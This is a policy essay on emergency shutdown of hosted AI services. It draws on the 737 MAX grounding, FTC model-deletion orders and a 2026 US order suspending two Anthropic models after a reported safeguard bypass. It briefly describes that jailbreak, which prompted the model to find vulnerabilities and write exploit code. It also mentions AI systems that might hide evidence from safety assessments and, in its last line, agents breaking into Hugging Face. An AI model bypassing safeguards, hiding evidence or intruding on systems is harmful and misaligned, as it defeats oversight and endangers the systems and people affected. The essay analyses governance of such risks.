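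Milder measures can also let a host act at a lower probability of harm. Suppose disabling one risky function costs 100 and averts 500 of the loss, while shutting the model down costs 400 and averts 900. The host should disable the function once the probability of harm passes 20%, and shut the model down only once it passes 75%.

In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, describes companies that want contract terms allowing them to halt a vendor's AI. She advises them to decide beforehand how and at what level to intervene, so that they don't disable technology they rely on. Some repairs don't require a halt. Perez recounts that Tesla's 2023 recall of two million cars consisted of a software update, and that every car stayed on the road.

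### Preserving or deleting a stopped model

A host will be more willing to stop a model on weak evidence if it can restart the model after a false alarm. A restart requires the weights, the settings and filters used with them, and the records investigators will want. The preservation clause in the AI Kill Switch Act, Anthropic's promise to keep retired models' weights and China's record-keeping rule for human-like services each cover part of this.

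The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has sometimes ordered companies to destroy their models. Everalbum, the company behind a photo app, trained a face-recognition model on users' pictures without proper consent. Deleting only the pictures would have let the company keep the model, so the 2021 order gave Everalbum 90 days to destroy any models or algorithms it had developed with the data. A later order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid also required deletion, and banned the company from using facial recognition in its shops for five years.

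| | Suspension with preservation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| If the order was a mistake | The company can restart the model | The company must train the model again, if it can |
| Evidence | Investigators can rerun and examine the model | Investigators have only the records and results they saved |
| Gain from the violation | The company keeps an asset it may use later | The company loses the asset |
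| Main risk | Someone steals or secretly uses the stored copy | Someone keeps a copy despite the order |

Deletion suits a case like Everalbum's, where the company should never have had the model and keeping it would have rewarded the violation. It is less suitable for a faulty but lawfully trained model, because the fault may be repairable and other developers could learn from it. Deletion is the safer choice for a model that could help cause mass death, once investigators have finished with it.

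Neither kind of order is easy to enforce. Perez notes that both FTC orders relied on the companies' sworn statements that they had complied. Preservation is easier to check in one respect, because an inspector can ask to see the stored copy, but the inspector can't be sure that no one is running another. A fixed-term ban, like Rite Aid's, at least lets the regulator watch for visible use, and when it ends, nobody has to rebuild anything.

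### How the 737 MAX returned to service

A suspended system needs a way to return to service. The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented example from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded it on 13 March 2019 after two crashes.

The FAA first tried a milder measure than grounding the fleet. After the Lion Air crash in October 2018, it let the planes keep flying and told pilots to follow a revised procedure if the automatic trim malfunctioned. A second plane crashed in Ethiopia four months later. When satellite data and wreckage suggested a link between the crashes, the FAA grounded the fleet without waiting for anyone to establish the cause. The order let planes already in the air finish their flights, since they could stop safely only by landing.

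According to the FAA (2020), the review identified seven safety issues and required a correction for each. In both crashes, false readings from a single sensor had led the flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors, act only once per event and leave the pilots enough control to recover. The review also found a very unlikely computer fault, which investigators looking only for the cause of the crashes might have missed. The fault would have required quick action by the pilots, and Boeing added a monitor to catch it.

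Validation took much longer than the decision to halt. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) lists simulated failures, software audits, trials with crews from four airlines and a certification flight test. Regulators from Brazil, Canada and Europe helped assess the new pilot training. A board of experts who had not worked on the original approval reviewed Boeing's fixes, and the FAA addressed all the board's recommendations on the return to service before lifting the order. The FAA spent more than 60,000 hours on the review.

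The FAA lifted the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. Before flying again, each plane needed new software, wiring changes, a sensor test and a readiness flight, according to an FAA notice, and airlines had to train their pilots. Ethiopia had not finished its investigation. The return therefore depended on evidence that the known dangers were gone, not on a fixed date or the end of every inquiry.

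### Which steps AI rules contain

| Step | 737 MAX | AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Emergency order to ground the fleet | Duties or powers to stop in seven of the forty documents Perez surveyed |
| Investigation | Seven safety issues identified | EU authorities can evaluate risky systems; several laws require incident reports |
| Fix | A correction for each issue | The EU, Vietnam and China require companies to correct faults |
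| Validation | Tests, audits and outside reviewers | Vietnam's agencies can require a reassessment; no law names the evidence needed to restart |
| Conditional return | Required work on every plane, plus pilot training | None |

Perez found that no AI rule specifies who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence. The staged return of Anthropic's models in June 2026 followed much the same course as that of the 737 MAX, including a government check of the filter Anthropic had added. But the parties improvised the process, and no statute would have settled a disagreement about whether the filter was good enough.

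Restarting a service without an investigation often leaves the fault in place. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents and judged that restoring the agents' own earlier state would have been enough in 35. In 56, they judged that the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. Claude classified the failures, and most of the tasks were benchmark questions, so the proportions may differ for business agents. If the wholesaler's agent misreads dates, it will keep making wrong bookings after a restart.

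An AI service probably can't wait 20 months for validation. Suspending a model for that long would in effect retire it, because it would be obsolete when it returned. Hosts could save time by preparing the tests before anything goes wrong. After a fix, they could rerun the requests that exposed the fault without letting the model act on them, then readmit a small group of customers before the rest. The wholesaler could have its agent propose bookings for a week, with a clerk approving each one, before letting it pay deposits again.

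Perez would require each emergency order to state the conditions for restarting and who may certify that they have been met. The order would expire after a short period unless the government showed again that it was needed. Expiry protects customers from an agency that forgets about them or has no reason to hurry, but it could also let a dangerous system restart because officials missed a deadline. That could not have happened with the 737 MAX, because its grounding had no end date. A short expiry seems right for a model that gives unreliable tax advice, but if a model might help someone build a biological weapon, the developer should have to show that the danger has gone before the model runs again.

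## Who should hold the power to stop an AI service

Someone also has to decide that a model must stop. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made that decision for two of Anthropic's models, using a law written to control exports. Anthropic complied but called the evidence too weak, a customer sued, and members of Congress questioned the department's use of the law.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. The public got Fable 5, which has filters that block requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned launch, and the government had not objected.

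On Thursday evening Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, told officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies contacted the administration. Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details.

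Anthropic did not do so. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

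The department apparently intended the letter to take the models offline. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei called the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that night after realising that the letter would effectively do this, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

### The evidence in dispute

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic objected that the government had offered only verbal evidence. It said that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known. It also argued that no developer can make a model impossible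 to trick, and that applying the same standard to everyone would therefore halt nearly all new releases.

Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models tested, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic was defending itself, but at least one outside expert, Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, agreed with it. She had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and said the government's response seemed far out of line with the findings.

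The government's supporters described a more serious fault. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the technique made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they were below Mythos's level.

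That last point has some merit. A small gap in the safeguards matters more on a stronger model, because the next technique might reach abilities that no other model has. But Anthropic maintains that Amazon's technique reached no such abilities, and the government disclosed no specific finding that it had. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). When asked about the analysis, he referred to CAISI, which is in another part of the department.

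The blogger thezvi supports the power to stop an AI service but rejects this use of it. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, he argues that the White House needs to be able to demand that a model go offline, and that Anthropic should have withdrawn Fable 5 when asked. But he concludes that there was no real bypass of the safeguards.

### How the models returned

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the National Security Agency judged the company's first changes inadequate. Anthropic then trained a new filter, which blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. This is hard to reconcile with the official's account,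 unless the researchers thought the safeguards were strong in general but left this one gap.

Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but returned first because its few users were known organisations. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for organisations on an approved list and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein had warned that the order might lock out some of the researchers needed to repair the fault. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

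The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. In exchange, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, Anthropic promised to report malicious use to officials, find and deal with security problems on its own initiative, and contribute to standards for later models.

### What the case proves about hosted services

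Anthropic cut off two models worldwide within five hours of receiving a letter. Less than three weeks later, it restored them with a new filter for every user of Fable 5. No developer could do that with published weights. The case also suggests that legal authority matters, because Anthropic refused the government's request by telephone but obeyed a binding order the same day.

It does not prove that the stop prevented any harm. If Anthropic's tests are right, anyone who wanted the help described in Amazon's report could have got it from another model that evening. In the terms of the earlier hosting example, the share of harm averted would then be close to zero for this technique, while the stop disrupted a service that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The stop may have prevented attacks that used another technique, but nobody has shown that it did.

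The order also came before any reported attack, and the host cooperated. The case therefore offers little evidence about stopping an agent in the middle of a task or enforcing an order against a company that resists.

### Whether using a model is an export

The letter cited two legal grounds. One lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when a product might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the second ground concerns particular countries, but the order covered every foreigner.

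Treating the use of a hosted model as an export was also new. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if they received neither the technology nor the source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members thought the existing law did not cover it.

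The department could reply that rivals can copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing the model to ordinary software. With much effort, an expert can reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. It is hard to see why the chance of copying a model from its answers should be treated more strictly.

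The order ended after 18 days, before a court could rule on it. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The department therefore remains free to use the same legal theory again.

### Suspensions in other countries

Other governments have suspended AI services on narrower grounds. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy until late April. In January 2026 Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, over sexualised deepfakes. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) and Arab News' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot*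 report Indonesia's terms for restoring access.

| Suspension | Grounds | Who lost access | Length | Terms of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT, 2023 | Use of personal data without a legal basis; no age check | Users in Italy | About four weeks | Privacy notices, a way to object to the use of one's data in training, an age check |
| Malaysia, Grok, 2026 | Sexualised deepfakes | Users in Malaysia | Just under two weeks | Confirmation that the platform had added safeguards |
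| Indonesia, Grok, 2026 | Sexualised deepfakes | Users in Indonesia | About three weeks | A written commitment from X, continued supervision, and a new suspension if violations recur |
| United States, Fable 5, 2026 | A way around safeguards against hacking | Everyone | 18 days | A new filter and security commitments |

All four ended within about a month, after the company changed its product or promised to. Each of the first three affected only one country, because a company or network operator can usually tell where a user is. The American order reached the whole world because Anthropic is an American company and the order depended on nationality. Malaysia could not have withdrawn Grok from Indonesia, but the US government withdrew Fable 5 from both countries, whose users had no vote or representative in the decision. The country that is home to most of the leading developers therefore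 has far more power to stop AI services than any other.

### A drilling ban that a court found too broad

In 2010 an American court blocked a much wider stop, the six-month drilling ban that followed the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Hornbeck Offshore Services had sued the Department of the Interior over the ban, and Perez recounts that the judge called it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters". The department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed.

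After the injunction, the department withdrew its order and issued a second one to the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed that finding because the injunction covered only the first order. The department therefore kept its power to issue such orders.

The June order seems to have had the opposite fault, since it singled out one company's models although other companies' models could apparently do the same things. Both cases should be judged by whether the stop covers the systems that share the danger. The US aviation regulator was right to ground every 737 MAX after two crashes, because every plane had the same flight-control software. Drilling rigs, by contrast, differ in equipment and crews, and AI models differ in abilities and safeguards, so a regulator that wants to halt several companies' models at once should have to show what they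 have in common.

### Perez's four questions

Perez argues that any arrangement for stopping a system must settle what can be halted, who may halt it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. Only the first was settled in June. Anthropic could cut off access, but it disagreed with the government about the other three questions, especially about who should have the last word on whether the model was safe.

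Railways have dealt with the same questions for much longer. Under the Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898, staff from engine drivers to gatekeepers carried small explosive charges. Anyone who saw an obstruction clipped charges to the rail, and a train that ran over one had to stop. If the driver then saw no further signal, he had to assume danger.

On a modern British train, a passenger who pulls the alarm between stations alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop. Railways have reason to be cautious, because one operator counted 219 malicious uses of the alarm in one year. But in 2013, smoke filled a carriage near Holland Park station in London, and when passengers pulled the alarm and noticed no response, about thirteen climbed out onto the track. Giving everyone the power to stop a system invites misuse, but people who see a danger and get no response may do something more dangerous.

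Most organisations that use AI can stop only their own use of it. If a furniture wholesaler discovers that an update has made its agent misread dates, it can stop the agent and report the fault, but it has no say in whether the provider keeps serving the same model to everyone else.

### Developers and their hosts

The developer can act fastest and usually knows most about the model, but it loses revenue when it stops the service. This conflict of interest could get worse as AI takes over more of the developer's work. Perez quotes a policy in which Anthropic anticipates that AI systems may one day do much of the research behind its risk assessments and may be good at hiding evidence. Anthropic recommends very high standards of evidence for such assessments, but Perez considers this a poor defence against a system that can tamper with the evidence.

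Agreed standards would still help. Since June, Anthropic has been working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to score methods of bypassing safeguards. A method would score higher if it gave an attacker abilities that other tools don't, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to use, and was easy to find. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. A shared scale would at least have given the two sides specific criteria to argue about. But the companies writing the scale sell the models it will be applied to, so a government should check it against real cases before relying on it.

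Cloud companies could stop a developer that refuses to act, but their interests are mixed too. Amazon invests in Anthropic, supplies its computing and offers its models to Amazon's own customers. Perez cites the ruling by the European Union's highest court that required Google to remove certain links from searches for people's names. The rule worked efficiently because Google controlled access to many websites, but it left Google to weigh each person's privacy against the public's interest in the information. Deciding which models are too dangerous would be a harder judgement, and cloud companies have less experience of making it, so they are better suited to carrying out somebody else's order.

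Orders to stop an AI service need legal force. Security firms and internet registries joined to contain the Conficker computer worm after 2008, but one participant said the group couldn't make its members do anything, "because they'd quit".

### Agencies and political misuse

A government agency can act within hours, employ its own experts and answer to elected politicians, but those politicians are also the main risk. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, whose department had earlier tried to blacklist Anthropic, celebrated the June order as proof that he had been right to expel the company. The order may still have had an honest motive, but nobody could check this because there was no published standard to judge the order against.

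The department also gained influence that Congress had not given it. The president's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government their models before release. Under its terms, nothing in the relevant section authorised compulsory licensing. In July Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they didn't take part in the scheme. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* reports that in late June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers at the government's request. One person familiar with the June order called the result "a de-facto licensing regime".

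Kessler also confirmed that no other department had reviewed the letter, and said none had to. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies. Rozenshtein thinks that if the federal government wants to switch models on and off, Congress must set the standards and the procedure.

Amodei had asked for something similar days before the letter arrived. He wanted the government to be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". One such protection would be a duty to test comparable models from other companies and publish the results within a few days of an order. If those models could do the same things, the agency would have to restrict them too or lift the order.

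### Courts and independent bodies

Judges are better protected from political pressure but can act only when somebody brings a case. American courts also require more than a possibility of irreparable harm before they grant a preliminary injunction, so they would probably refuse many precautionary stops. Perez considers courts least able to deal with a catastrophe that unfolds before anyone can assemble the evidence. Courts are more useful for reviewing a stop that someone else has ordered, if they can do it quickly. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow an appeal, but the order would stay in force during the appeal.

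An independent body of experts could judge the evidence without a commercial or electoral interest in the outcome. Existing bodies have little power. The EU's scientific panel can warn the European Commission about a general-purpose model, but it cannot demand access to the model or require anyone to act on the warning. Connecticut will approve up to five organisations to check AI models in a trial from 2027 to 2030, but developers can decline to take part. In September 2026 Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside the leading laboratories, with the same access as employees and a right to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this, but only by contract.

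### One decision-maker or several

The law could also divide the power among several bodies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency, an expert panel and a court each miss a dangerous model 30% of the time and mistake a harmless one for dangerous 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, how often their joint decision is wrong depends heavily on how many of them must agree to a shutdown.

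| Rule | Chance that a dangerous model keeps running | Chance that a harmless model is stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can order a stop | 2.7% | 27.1% |
| Two must agree | 21.6% | 2.8% |
| All three must agree | 65.7% | 0.1% |

A law could use the first rule for the first few days and the second rule after that. About 97% of dangerous models would then be stopped at once, and 78% would stay stopped. Of harmless models, 27% would be interrupted briefly and less than 3% for longer. Decisions about the longer stop should be more accurate than these figures suggest, because the three bodies would have had a few days to examine the model.

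Dividing the power among three bodies relies on the weak assumption that they will judge independently. If all three rely on the same report, as they might well have done in June, they will tend to make the same mistake. Dividing the power helps only if the panel can test the model itself and the court can hear from both sides.

### Perez's proposals

Perez would first require every company that controls part of an AI system to maintain a way to stop that part, and to use it when ordered. The companies would agree on a plan before the system goes into use. An agency could then order cloud companies, model hosts and the services that connect agents to their tools to interrupt a specified activity if necessary to prevent serious and imminent harm. The agency would have to give reasons and limit disruption to other users, and anyone affected could get a prompt review.

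The June order would have failed most of these tests. It gave no detailed reasons, had no end date and stopped every use of the models instead of only the one that worried the government.

Perez also wants more people to contribute evidence. Companies that use high-risk AI could see the provider's test procedures. Under the EU's AI Act they must report a serious incident to the provider first, but Perez would have them tell the authority at the same time. If the authority received a credible report that a stop might be needed, it would have to investigate and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. Outside evaluators would have a legal right to inspect models and challenge a developer's findings. California and Connecticut already forbid leading developers to punish safety staff who report a catastrophic danger.

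These changes would have improved the argument in June, when the public had to choose between a company's tests and the government's assurances. The requirement that harm be imminent is more questionable. Evaluators could find that a hosted model can guide a novice through making a pathogen before anyone plans to use it that way. An agency bound by this requirement could then have to wait for signs of an attack. For harm on that scale, strong evidence that the model has this ability should be enough to justify a brief suspension.

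### Acting too late

Agencies and courts mostly order stops after something has gone wrong, and sometimes later than they could. China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, and European regulators followed on 12 March. The US regulator, which had approved the plane, was the last major authority to act, on 13 March. Passengers were safer because several regulators could each ground the plane in their own airspace without waiting for the US. Countries can protect themselves similarly by blocking a hosted model within their borders, as Malaysia and Indonesia did with Grok.

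Some harms happen too fast for any of these institutions to act. If agents are emptying bank accounts or spreading through a hospital's network, whoever operates the affected system needs advance permission to cut them off and explain afterwards. Hugging Face did this when OpenAI's agents broke in.
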